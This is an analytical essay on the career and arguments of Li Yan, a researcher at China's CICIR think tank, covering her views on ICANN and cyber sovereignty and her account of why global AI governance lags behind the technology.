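# Li Yan of CICIR on China's role in internet and AI governance

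## Who Li Yan is and the dispute over who governs the internet

Li Yan (李艳) is a Chinese researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing that advises the Chinese leadership on foreign affairs. She heads its Institute of Science, Technology and Cyber Security. For much of her career she worked on who should set the rules for the internet, but more recently she has written mostly about who should set them for AI.

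That path is the main reason to read her, because she applies arguments from internet governance to AI governance and works at an institution whose reports Chinese officials receive. In October 2026, for example, she traced the Global South's growing demand for control over its own technology to those countries' experience in the internet era (Li 2026, *全球技术治理范式的基本逻辑与迭代演进*, "The basic logic and evolution of the paradigm of global technology governance").

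The most clearly dated account of her early career comes from Sweden's Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP), which hosted her as a visiting fellow in November and December 2014. According to ISDP's *Li Yan*, she took a bachelor's degree in international trade and a master's in geographical economics at Lanzhou University, then joined CICIR's Institute of Information Security and Social Development in 2001. She therefore came to internet governance from economics rather than engineering or law. By 2014 she was a deputy director in charge of internet governance research and was studying for a doctorate in information security. ISDP also published her paper on reforming internet governance in 2015.

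She was still deputy director in July 2017 but was signing articles as director by November 2025. Her writing on AI includes Li (2024), *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial intelligence and national security"), and Li's *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opens the research section of a new Fudan University journal and gives her current title as director and research professor. Another Li Yan at CICIR writes on US politics. China-US Focus' *Li Yan* gives that person's name only in Latin letters and lists them as director of CICIR's President's Office.

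### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

CICIR sits under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says this in *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR)* and adds that CICIR significantly influences how state and Party leaders think about foreign policy. The South China Morning Post's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* also reports that CICIR is affiliated with the ministry.

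The fullest treatment is an older one, *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), compiled in August 2011 by the Open Source Center, then the US government's office for analysing foreign media. Its analysts worked only from published material, which varies a lot in quality. The best source is a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a journal of China's official Xinhua News Agency, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Chinese media rarely acknowledge the link, so this article is stronger evidence than foreign reports. Geng Huichang, president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993, also went on to the ministry and became its minister in 2007, but the analysts found no other senior ministry official who had worked at CICIR.

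The other evidence deserves less weight. Two Hong Kong magazines with a sensational style agreed that CICIR does research for the ministry but disagreed about whether it was formally the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, gave a more useful account, in which the ministry covers most of CICIR's bills but CICIR's "principal customer" is the Communist Party's top foreign policy body, the Foreign Affairs Leading Group.

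CICIR describes its own work more blandly, according to the Open Source Center's summary. It submits research to "relevant government departments", takes on commissioned projects, publishes journals, runs exchanges with foreign scholars and teaches graduate students. In 2011 it had about 380 staff, including 150 research fellows and associate research fellows. It came sixth in the country in a 2006 Chinese ranking based partly on how many reports and consultations each institute gave the government. It focuses most on the United States, the subject of 53 percent of the articles on foreign affairs in its main Chinese journal between June 2009 and December 2010.

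CICIR's internal reports rarely become public. One did in May 2020, when the South China Morning Post reported on a CICIR paper that warned Beijing of a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak that could push relations with Washington into confrontation. Lee (2020) retold the episode for Korean readers in *China's think tanks*. The warning was blunt and written for officials. Li's published articles are likely to be more guarded than her institute's internal reports.

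Li probably knows how officials see the issue, and she is unlikely to publish something they would find unacceptable, so her articles are decent evidence of which arguments are respectable in Beijing. They are not government statements, which come from officials. When CICIR and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy arranged a China-Europe Cyber Dialogue in November 2025, for example, Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, set out China's position. A match between one of Li's articles and a later policy does not prove that she influenced it, because she might have known the policy was coming and explained it in advance.

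### Dialogues and conference remarks

Much of Li's contact with foreigners has been through unofficial talks. Diplomats call these Track 2 when only non-officials take part and Track 1.5 when officials join in a private capacity. By 2014, according to ISDP, she was active in Sino-US and Sino-EU dialogues on cyber security and internet governance and in internet roundtables with the British. ISDP does not list the rounds she attended, so accounts of particular meetings are evidence about the setting she worked in but not about what she said there.

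The main channel with the American side was a cybersecurity dialogue between CICIR and CSIS. A participant in the tenth round, held in Beijing in January 2017, described it for the US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). Officials, think tank analysts and academics met off the record. In some rounds, each side explained how it might respond to a hypothetical cyberattack and what it would expect from the other. At the tenth round, the Chinese participants doubted Washington's evidence that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, and some thought the American response was too late and too weak to deter anyone. They did not speak as official representatives, and they differed among themselves.

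The European counterpart is the Sino-European Cyber Dialogue, which CICIR hosted with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). By HCSS's count, the sixth meeting, in Hangzhou in November 2016, drew 36 participants, with nine European countries represented. The eighth, in Beijing in September 2019, drew 42. More than 50 academics and officials attended the ninth, in Berlin in October 2021, where the agenda included cybercrime, data protection, internet governance and AI. HCSS used the track labels loosely, calling the 2019 meeting Track 1.5 and the 2021 meeting Track 2, even though ministry officials and European cyber ambassadors attended in 2021.

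*Experts emphasize 'balance' in internet governance* (Song, 2017) reports a speech Li gave in Beijing on 12 July 2017, in which she warned her audience never to "belittle the power of technologies and cognition". She argued that nobody could foresee what the internet would change within ten years, and that it was "unpredictable" whether the structure of internet governance would undergo a revolutionary change. This was cautious for an analyst at a state institute, who could have forecast that China's preferred model would win.

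By November 2025 Li was writing about AI. Li (2025), *在乌镇聆听科技行业青年精英的声音* ("Listening to the young elite of the technology industry in Wuzhen"), is an opinion piece she wrote for the *Global Times* after that year's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which China hosts annually. She was responding to a panel of young technology figures known as the "Six Little Dragons". Li praised them for what she called technological long-termism, which means treating AI as something that needs years of investment and work across disciplines, rather than as a quick way to make money. She also compared China and the United States fairly evenly, writing that America leads upstream, in original algorithms and chip design, while China is strong in engineering, data and the range of places where it can use AI.

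Her tone was sharper at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, where she argued that the United States is trying to dominate the global AI ecosystem, including its international standards and rules, to turn a technical lead into institutional control. Jia (2026), in *从芯片到规则，美国想把全球AI生态"一口吃下"* ("From chips to rules, the US wants to swallow the global AI ecosystem in one bite"), reported that she offered a framework of five chains: technology, capital, resources, production and supply, and governance. She contrasted it with the American idea of a "technology stack" and with the "five-layer cake" of Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. Unlike Huang's layers, which describe an industry, Li's list includes rule-making, alongside chips and money, as something countries compete for. Chinese officials came to see the internet's rules the same way.

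### ICANN, and two ways of making rules

Every device on the internet needs a numeric address, and domain names such as example.org save people from remembering the numbers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California, coordinates both so that a name leads to the same place wherever someone types it. The central record-keeping is called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). ICANN has no power over what people publish online, but it keeps the shared list of names, and for years it did so under a contract with the US government.

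Washington announced in 2014 that it would give up this role, and the contract lapsed in October 2016. Oversight passed to what ICANN calls the global multistakeholder community, and a new body, Public Technical Identifiers, took over the daily work. *后移交时代的全球网络空间治理新模式* (2017) ("A new model of global cyberspace governance after the transition") records Chu Nan of the China Internet Network Information Center saying at the Shanghai Forum in May 2017 that nobody had yet tested the community's new powers to hold ICANN to account, and that it was unclear how Chinese participants could take part effectively.

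Multistakeholder governance means that governments, companies, engineers and civil society make the rules together. At ICANN, governments sit on an advisory committee, where they can press their views but do not run the organisation. Multilateral governance means that states make the rules, usually through the United Nations, and other groups have whatever role the states allow them. Supporters of the multistakeholder model point out that the people who run the networks take part in the decisions and that no single government can disrupt the system to get its way. Critics reply that open meetings favour those with the money and staff to attend regularly, who are disproportionately American. The multilateral model gives a small country the same formal standing as a large one. It also gives governments that censor the internet more say over how it works.

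China's official position leans heavily towards the second model. In his *Opening Remarks by Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs* at the November dialogue with Europe, Wang (2025) called for multilateral rules and rejected "house rules" drawn up by a few countries. In May 2026, Wang's *Remarks* at the UNIDIR Cyber Stability Conference (2026) put the will to uphold multilateralism first among the lessons of nearly thirty years of UN talks on cyber security. Those talks now continue in a permanent UN body on the security of information and communications technologies, which opened its first plenary meeting in July 2026. China sent it a position paper in which digital sovereignty is a central theme, according to CGAIG's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026).

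This position rests on cyber sovereignty, the idea that each state has authority over the internet within its territory and an equal say in international rules. Li's employer, CICIR, helped write one of the standard Chinese statements of this idea, *Network Sovereignty* (2019), released with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University through the World Internet Conference. The Chinese text treats cyber sovereignty as the natural extension of state sovereignty and derives several rights from it. Independence is a state's right to choose its own path of development and way of managing the network, free from outside interference. Equality, which the text takes from the UN Charter, is the right to take part in international governance on equal terms with other states. Jurisdiction includes the power to legislate for national security and the public interest.

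Every government passes laws about the internet, and hardly anyone denies that states may do so. The dispute is over how far the principle extends. The 2019 definition covers information as well as cables and servers, so it would shield China's blocking and filtering from foreign criticism. The demand for equality raises a different problem, because ICANN was never designed as a forum of equal states.

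The two positions are closer in places than their slogans. According to CFR, the Chinese participants in the January 2017 dialogue with CSIS praised the IANA handover and worried about political interference under President Trump. Although the handover transferred power to a multistakeholder body, their praise makes sense if they objected to one government having a privilege the others lacked, because the handover ended that privilege.

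Li's own position, as of October 2026, also combines elements of both sides of the dispute. She holds that sovereign states remain the final guarantor in any system of technology governance. Multistakeholder ideas date from the start of the information age, she writes, but in practice states have led, and companies and social organisations draw much of their authority from what states delegate to them. Yet she also expects a multistakeholder structure to prevail in the long run. In her version, the government leads public governance, the market drives innovation and other actors take part in an "orderly" way. An ICANN veteran would know the term "multistakeholder" but probably not recognise this arrangement, because governments at ICANN have an advisory role.

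ICANN's history partly supports Li's claim about delegation. She is right about the period up to 2016, when a private body kept the internet's central records because a government had hired it to. No state has held such a contract since then, and the system has kept working. Li could answer that ICANN is still a Californian company subject to American courts. That is true, but it is a weaker kind of dependence than the one she describes, and a defender of ICANN would say that every organisation is subject to the courts of the place where it is based.

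## Her case for China's approach to the internet and to data

In *Reforming Internet Governance and the Role of China*, Li (2015) argued that China has an important role in reforming the way the internet works. She wanted China to press for further reform of bodies such as ICANN, whose American contract had not yet lapsed, and to cooperate more with other countries. She also wanted it to correct what she saw as the misconception that its approach is "state-centric".

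Several scholars outside China would defend that label. Her complaints about ICANN are easier to agree with. She had made them in a magazine article ten months earlier, when Washington's reputation for overseeing the internet was at a low point.

### Snowden and the American offer

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking documents that showed how widely the agency spied on internet traffic. Other countries could accept the US government's contract with ICANN only if they trusted that government, and after the leaks many did not, even though the spying did not depend on ICANN, whose list of names contains no messages. RAND's *Net Gain* (2014) noted that the scandal had revived calls to change how the world governs the internet.

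Some of these calls came from inside the system. In October 2013 ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, were among the bodies that issued the Montevideo Statement. According to Li's *Who Rules the Internet?* (2014), the statement condemned American monitoring and called for ICANN to be globalised. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System* (2016), a briefing for members of Congress, the US Commerce Department announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to hand over its role, perhaps as early as September 2015.

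Li thought Washington was trying to relieve the pressure, and she doubted that much would change. In Beijing Review (2014), she recalled that when ICANN began in 1998, the US government already planned to hand the organization's management to the private sector once the time was ripe. Eighteen months seemed to her too short to agree on a plan with international support. She also found the phrase "global multistakeholder community" vague, because nobody had settled whether an existing institution should take over or a new one was needed.

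Her more serious complaint was that the offer excluded the top-level domains of the US government and military, as well as authority over the root servers, the machines that computers consult to find out who runs .com or .cn. She concluded that American control over the core of the internet was unlikely to change fundamentally even if the handover went ahead.

She supported this with a congressional research report from April 2013, which she read as saying that the government should maximise its influence over ICANN while resisting a larger role for the UN. This is weaker evidence than she made it sound, because she was probably referring to a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and doesn't make policy. But she was right about the policy. In 2016 the Service still listed the United States among the governments that thought ICANN's multistakeholder model was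 the best way to govern the internet.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) in Beijing, which handles domain name registration in China, was less gloomy than Li. It expected that the transfer, once completed, would free the internet from unilateral American control and "fundamentally" change one country's dominance, though it warned that Washington might reject any plan it disliked. CNNIC had some reason for optimism because its head had just joined the group coordinating the handover, as it announced in *Li Xiaodong Selected into IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group*.

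RAND worried instead that power might pass from ICANN to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which governments vote. It warned that Beijing and Moscow could then push aside the companies and civil groups at ICANN and make blocking websites look legitimate.

### What the handover settled

The handover came a year after the first target date, so Li was right about the timetable. She was also right that the ITU would not take over, since the Americans had ruled that out.

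Li was right that the transition would leave out the root servers of the domain name system, but Washington gave up more than she had expected. Every root server publishes the same master list, the root zone file, which records who runs each top-level domain. Before the transition, the US government had the right to check changes to that file. CNNIC (2016) explained that this right would pass to the multistakeholder communities. The file matters more than the servers because a country whose domain disappeared from it would become very hard to reach by name, whichever servers published the list.

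The handover met her most basic demand, that one government should stop supervising a body that serves everybody. It didn't give other governments more power over ICANN, but it is not clear that Li wanted them to run it. In her article, she welcomed UN and ITU work on internet governance but ended with a call for joint effort by "all parties" rather than a plan for the UN to take charge.

In the final debate in Washington over the IANA transition, both sides cited China as a warning. CircleID's *China Shows Positive Attitude Towards IANA Transition* (2016) quotes Larry Strickling, the Commerce Department official in charge, who argued that blocking the transition would strengthen the case for putting governments in control through the UN. Senator Ted Cruz argued that completing it would give influence to governments that censor. Li's 2014 article supports Strickling's argument. While the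 contract lasted, a Chinese analyst could plausibly describe multistakeholder governance as American control under another name, which became much harder after 2016.

Li seems to have become less sure where internet governance was heading. In 2014 she thought it "foreseeable" that reform would enter a crucial period within a few years. By July 2017, nine months after the handover, she called the future structure of internet governance unpredictable and added, as Song reported, that no one could predict what new norms technology would bring. She might have been cautious because she was speaking to an audience, but her doubt could also have come from seeing Washington give up a power she had expected it to keep.

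### Sovereignty and data

No text on data security or cross-border data has been found under Li's name alone. The closest is a joint text on cyber sovereignty, *网络主权:理论与实践(3.0版)* ("Sovereignty in cyberspace: theory and practice, version 3.0"), which CICIR and seven other Chinese institutions launched in September 2021. Li was one of ten experts in the group behind it, which included one from outside China, Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield. Her membership suggests that she accepted the text's argument, but not that she wrote any particular part.

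Like the 2019 statement that CICIR helped write, the text gives each state authority over the networks and data in its territory. It also extends that authority to online activity abroad that has a "genuine and substantial connection" with the state. In return, states must not enter another country's networks without permission or use them for surveillance, theft or sabotage. This rule would prohibit both the surveillance that Snowden revealed and the hacking of foreign networks that Western governments have often blamed on China.

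The group treats sovereignty online as binding law, so a state that breaks into another's systems commits a legal wrong. It cites official papers from France, Germany and the Netherlands, which support a rule against hacking across borders well. They don't support everything else the text draws from sovereignty, including restricting information that harms public order at home, because a government can object to foreign spying without believing that it may decide what its citizens read.

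The text makes a much smaller claim about the part of the internet where ICANN works. It divides cyberspace into physical, logical, application and social layers, and places technical standards in the logical layer. A state may set its own standards there if it honours its international obligations and keeps the internet compatible. At the application layer, the state may manage what people publish and stop foreign organisations from spreading what it considers distortions. A Chinese analyst could therefore consistently support a single global domain name system and defend heavy censorship.

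On data, the group relies on European examples, pointing out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation strictly controls transfers of personal data out of Europe and applies to some activity outside it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only authoritarian governments want control over data. However, the regulation gives individuals rights over their data that they can use against companies and public authorities. Data sovereignty is a right of the state, so a country can have a lot of it while its people have very little privacy.

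The scheme also has no rule for deciding between two states that claim authority over the same data. Suppose a company in Shanghai stores the records of German customers. China can claim authority because the data is on its territory, and Germany can argue that the company's activity has a genuine and substantial connection with Germany. Both claims fit the text, which lets a state that needs help with such a claim abroad ask other countries for it in a spirit of self-restraint, comity and reciprocity. The group concedes that countries' interests sometimes conflict and that geopolitical tension has slowed talks on cross-border data.

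### Is "state-centric" a misconception?

When Li objects to the label, she could mean either that Chinese companies, engineers and civil groups take part in governing the internet or that they do so as the government's equals. There is decent evidence that they take part, but her own later writing makes it hard to believe that they are equals, because the state leads in the arrangement she described in 2026.

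China's official wording allows for non-state participation. In May 2016 the ambassador to Britain, Liu Xiaoming, said in London that cyberspace needs both "multilateral" and "multi-party" participation, according to the Chinese news site 浙江在线 (2016). He listed governments, international organisations, companies, the technical community, civil groups and individual citizens as participants. Li and her co-authors use the same two terms and describe sovereign states as the key actors in cyberspace. Neither version explains what happens when the other parties disagree with the state.

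China's record also gives Li some support. Its engineers developed the country's domain name system largely by working with foreign colleagues through the 1990s and 2000s. Creemers (2015), in *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance*, drew on work by Duan Qing to describe the heads of private internet companies as a "somewhat autonomous community". The internet was the only strategic sector of the economy in which large private firms played a significant role. Creemers also cited Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, among those who thought the Chinese state had improvised and learned as it went along. That view is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials directed everything from the start. Officials did not always act together either, as when the internet regulator and the foreign ministry sent separate delegations to a conference on cyberspace in The Hague.

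But Creemers was mainly describing how the Party tightened its control. In February 2014 Xi Jinping became chair of a new central group on cybersecurity and information technology. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, put the Cyberspace Administration of China in charge of all online content. CNNIC began reporting to the Cyberspace Administration, as did the Internet Society of China, the industry's link to government. Li's paper appeared in February 2015, so she was asking China to shed the "state-centric" label just as its internet governance was becoming more centralised.

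This affects how much weight to give to Chinese participation abroad. CNNIC's head was on the committee that planned the ICANN handover, which looks like participation by the technical community, but his organisation answered to a government regulator. He may well have given honest engineering advice. However, Beijing and the engineers both wanted the American contract to end, so we can't tell from his presence what would have happened if they had disagreed.

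Creemers (2016) called Beijing's approach "state-dominated" and contrasted it sharply with the multistakeholder one. Galloway and He, in *China and Technical Global Internet Governance*, wrote that since the late 1990s Beijing had been trying to reform a regime dominated by the US government and non-state actors. If they are right about who dominated it, American privilege was only part of what Beijing might have wanted to change. The end of the US contract removed that privilege but left the non-state actors with more power.

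Li's 2014 article listed NetMundial, a conference that Brazil and ICANN were to hold within weeks, among the signs that reform was advancing. China argued there for the word "multilateral", the final document left it out, and China refused to sign, along with Russia, Iran, India and others, according to China Media Project's *China's cyber diplomacy* (2015). A government happy to share authority with companies and civil groups would probably not have held out for that word. Li's other examples of progress were also mostly the work of states or UN bodies: a code of conduct from China and Russia, talks between China and the United States, a series of conferences started by Britain, and studies at the UN and ITU.

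China's own forum, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, also does little to support her case. Outsiders could evidently take part, but the Chinese state decided whom to invite. The Internet Governance Project, a research group associated with Mueller, described the conference as a state-directed, invitation-only event where a few selected business executives meet Party officials. The group was less critical of the foreigners who took part. When ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was criticized for agreeing to co-chair an advisory committee for the conference, the group pointed out that he wasn't the only supporter of multistakeholder governance on it, since the head of the Asia-Pacific address registry had also joined.

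The best evidence against Li on this point may be the Montevideo Statement, which she cited to criticise Washington. ICANN signed it while under contract to the US government, which offered to give up its role five months later. CNNIC seems very unlikely to sign a similar statement about Chinese surveillance. Li's later claim that non-state bodies draw much of their authority from states fits CNNIC fairly well, but it doesn't easily explain why ICANN could criticise the government it worked for.

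## Her account of why AI rules lag behind AI

Li's internet articles were about who should control a system that already worked. AI had no equivalent of ICANN to reform, and she approached it through national security instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Li (2024) divides the subject into two questions. The first is why AI matters to national security and what effects it has. She calls this the "sense of security" problem because it concerns what people understand. The second is how a country can protect itself in practice. She calls this "securitization", meaning designing and controlling a process that leaves the state better able to act.

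She thought that research had fallen behind practice and lacked a framework of much practical use. The five-page article appeared in a technical journal published by an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. The journal's readers probably cared more about what to build than about theories of security.

Most scholars of international relations use "securitization" differently. In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others in what became the Copenhagen School used it for a political move in which a leader declares something an existential threat, an audience accepts this, and the government takes measures it could not otherwise justify. The move can succeed whether or not the threat is real, so these scholars tend to be suspicious of it. Du (2019), in *Confrontation or Dialogue?*, looked for such language in American government documents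 on AI, then examined how friendly countries such as Germany, France and Japan responded. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, applied the idea to China and found that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

A country can have too little securitization in Li's 2024 sense of the term. The drawback of her version is that it includes no warning about having too much. Some Chinese scholars don't think it needs one. Guo Siyuan and Liu Yuejin (2024), in *国家安全和事物的国家安全属性* ("National security and the national security attribute of things"), treat the over-extension of national security as essentially a cognitive bias, which a properly defined theory rules out. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to object that a security measure goes too far.

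Li does object to securitization, at least when the measure is American. In an October 2026 column for the business outlet Yicai, she accused Washington of "securitizing" industrial competition, using the same Chinese word (安全化) that had described a useful task two years earlier. She can hold both views if she thinks some threats are real and others invented, but she then needs a way to distinguish them.

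### What is missing

Her 2026 article in *Global AI Innovative Governance* moves from the security of one country to rules for all of them. By a governance gap she means that existing institutions cannot keep up with what people need from them. She finds the gap in four places:

- Mechanisms: most global AI governance consists of principles, declarations and voluntary codes, with few binding rules and little enforcement.
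- Capacity: the world has no joint system for spotting, tracing and answering automated cyberattacks, deepfakes, malicious changes to models or AI agents that escape control.
- Efficiency: the technology changes in months, weeks or even days, while negotiations take years.
- Equity: rich countries and big technology companies dominate, so the rules favour them and neglect developing countries.

She counts more than 50 AI initiatives, pledges and voluntary codes around the world, but there are few rules that companies or governments have to obey.

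Equity can conflict with the other items on Li's list. A few countries with strong AI industries could probably write binding rules fairly quickly, which would narrow the gaps in mechanisms, capacity and efficiency but exclude most of the world. Including nearly 200 governments would be fairer but much slower. Li wants both speed and fairness, but she does not say in her list which should take priority.

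### Why the rules come late

Li blames the gap on the technology itself, the normal slowness of regulation, and geopolitics, which she thinks reinforce one another. She denies that unwilling governments or badly designed institutions alone explain it.

She argues that AI is the first technology that can learn, reason and improve on its own, and that it has spread into the economy, government and war before anyone understands its limits. She says the combatants in the wars in Ukraine and Iran used AI systematically. She concludes that there is no earlier experience to copy and that countries can only learn by trial and error. This seems too strong. At the end of the same article, she uses the history of steam, electricity and the internet to show that global rules for a new technology always take a long time, and countries can presumably learn other things from that history too.

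Li uses the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980, to explain why regulation lags behind AI. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing its course is expensive. Li adds that bad regulation is also hard to undo, which makes governments more hesitant to regulate.

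The European Union's AI Act shows how long the delay can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

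In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. For most of the roughly fourteen months between these scores, the Commission couldn't yet enforce the European duties.

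This does not prove that the Act was out of date when enforcement began. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not danger, and a duty to test models for serious risks still makes sense as they get better at maths. The Commission can also adjust some of the Act's technical thresholds without rewriting the law.

The Act's early history suggests that legislating faster is not enough. The 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, so lawmakers had time to write rules for the models behind it. If Brussels had finished in a year, its law would have missed the most important development in the field. Collingridge's dilemma is partly that lawmakers don't know how a technology will develop, and legislating faster would not have told them.

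A government can regulate AI quickly when it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so the delay is not quite the "objective law" that Li takes it for. China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, although they were narrower than the European Act, covering services offered to the public in one country and concentrating heavily on content. The slowest part of making global rules is getting rival governments to agree, so there, at least, I would put more weight on geopolitics than Li does in her even-handed list.

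### The four paradoxes

Li argues that these causes produce four "paradoxes", though most are closer to ordinary trade-offs. She considers the one between security control and innovation the most direct and universal. As an example, she contrasts Europe with the United States. Critics accuse Europe's strict law of hurting small companies, while the looser US federal approach drew complaints that it let dangers build up.

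She regards the conflict between international coordination and national interests as the hardest to resolve. AI supply chains and risks cross borders, but rich countries want markets and control of standards, while poorer ones want technology and training. As evidence, she cites the international AI summits, which mostly produced voluntary guidelines. That outcome is fair evidence that governments disagree, but it doesn't show how much they would have agreed to if their interests had been closer.

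Disagreement over ethics is a less obvious problem. Governments broadly support UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI but interpret its principles differently. Li contrasts Western concern for individual rights and privacy with an Eastern emphasis on social well-being, security and harmony, and mentions social credit and autonomous weapons as points of disagreement. This division is too simple, since Japan is an Eastern country and led the G7's work on a code of conduct for AI in 2023. Li also lists political systems as a source of disagreement, and they probably explain more than culture does on a subject like social credit.

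She illustrates the conflict between national security and the global public interest with the case of Anthropic, an American AI developer. By her account, the US Department of War put the company on a restricted list in 2026, on national security grounds, because it refused to let its models be used for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. She cites no source and doesn't explain which legal power the department used or what the listing prevented Anthropic from doing, so the case works better as an illustration than as evidence about American policy.

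Even as an illustration, the dispute only partly fits. Li's main worry under this heading is that security policy splits supply chains and divides countries into camps, but this dispute was between a government and a company from its own country. She also does not address whether a Chinese developer could refuse a similar request from the Chinese military. It is hard to see how one could in the system she favours, where the state leads and companies take part in an orderly way.

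### Does safety hold back innovation?

Some rules do slow companies down. A developer that must test a model for three months sells it three months later, and a small firm feels the legal costs more than Google does. The European Commission seems to have accepted part of this argument in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. But Europe is weak evidence for the general claim, because its AI companies already trailed American ones before the Act existed.

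China is a better test, and Li doesn't use it. Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment if their generative AI services could influence public opinion, a stricter requirement than anything in US federal law at the time. Yet Chinese developers have done very well. Li wrote in May 2025 that the breakthrough of the Chinese company DeepSeek had intensified the rivalry with America. In August 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), the Fudan University body behind the journal that carried her article, described Chinese models as delivering "one global shock after another".

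A defender of Li could reply that the Chinese rules mostly concern what a model may tell the public, so they burden developers less than thorough tests for dangerous abilities would. That is plausible, but it would mean that the conflict depends on the rule, which is a narrower claim than hers. In her column from Wuzhen, Li also wrote as though responsibility and progress go together, crediting the young entrepreneurs' sense of ethics and social responsibility with helping AI develop in a steady and trustworthy way.

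### Competition with the United States

Li's columns are blunter about geopolitics than her journal article. In the *Global Times* on 29 May 2025, she argued that American pressure on Chinese technology began under Donald Trump's first administration and would continue after his second. She traced the pressure to the financial crisis of the late 2000s. After the crisis, she said, Americans began to blame globalisation for lost factories and trade deficits, and to see China as the main threat to their influence.

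She thought the change of president had altered the style of American policy more than its aim, which she argued was still to keep the United States dominant and leave China less room. Joe Biden justified controls by national security and worked through allies. His "small yard, high fence" policy placed tight restrictions on a limited set of technologies. Trump talked about preserving America's advantage, and preferred bilateral deals and winning foreign markets. Many Chinese specialists share her view. Cai Cuihong of Fudan also sees a shared purpose across the three administrations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

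Li thought Washington had moved past debating whether to decouple its technology industry from China's completely or "precisely", and by 2025 was decoupling field by field. Her examples all came from a few weeks that spring: a Justice Department rule restricting transfers of sensitive American data, an executive order cutting federal money for certain biological research with China and Iran, and new guidance on AI chips.

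Her institute's research team looked at the chip guidance more closely in CICIR's *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025), which does not carry her name. The Commerce Department had repealed Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI technology two days before it was due to take effect. The team thought this gave China little relief, because the replacement guidance included a warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. The team described American policy as an attempt to spread American AI abroad while stopping the spread of Chinese AI, and predicted that controls on China would only tighten.

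Events soon cast doubt on that prediction. The two governments escalated their restrictions during 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). By the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls because it feared upsetting the truce.

Li's own longer-term forecast has held up better. In April 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced several export control bills, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A month earlier the Commerce Department had invited American companies to assemble complete packages of AI technology for export. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance saw this invitation, together with plans for a tiered review of chip exports, as a move to a dual-track strategy, which is close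 to what the CICIR team had described. But relations were not uniformly hostile, and by November the two governments had made their AI talks a standing mechanism, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026).

In her October 2026 column, Li wrote that the controls had failed to achieve the expected results and had provoked opposition in the United States, citing a letter from nearly 200 American start-ups against a threat to restrict their use of Chinese open-source models. But she conceded that barriers can delay the spread of technology in places. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that delay was always their purpose (FDD 2025). It points out that Chinese founders have named the controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, as the main limit on their growth, and that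 Huawei's chips have slower memory and weaker connections.

The two sides are therefore closer on the facts than they sound. Li thinks the controls slow China a little, and FDD thinks they slow it a lot, but neither expects them to stop Chinese AI. The expert comment carried by Wired-Gov doesn't predict that either. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the delay is worth having.

Li's best argument against a country trying to freeze its lead in AI is that it may be protecting the wrong technology. She expects large language models to be replaced by something else, perhaps systems that model the physical world. This is a reasonable warning about restrictions on particular models, but it is less persuasive about restrictions on advanced chips, which developers would probably need for the new systems too.

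She accepts that competition between China and the United States is normal, but objects to turning it into a zero-sum contest between blocs. She points out that they used to cooperate, and that American AI pioneers such as Herbert Simon lectured in China as early as the 1970s.

### Who politicises AI?

In the 2026 article Li complains that "certain countries" care about being first, leading on standards and preserving their dominance, while neglecting the AI divide. She doesn't name them there, but her columns leave little doubt that she mainly means the United States. Her language also resembles the Chinese government's. In January 2025 a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching national security and politicising trade and technology, as the Global Times (2025) reported.

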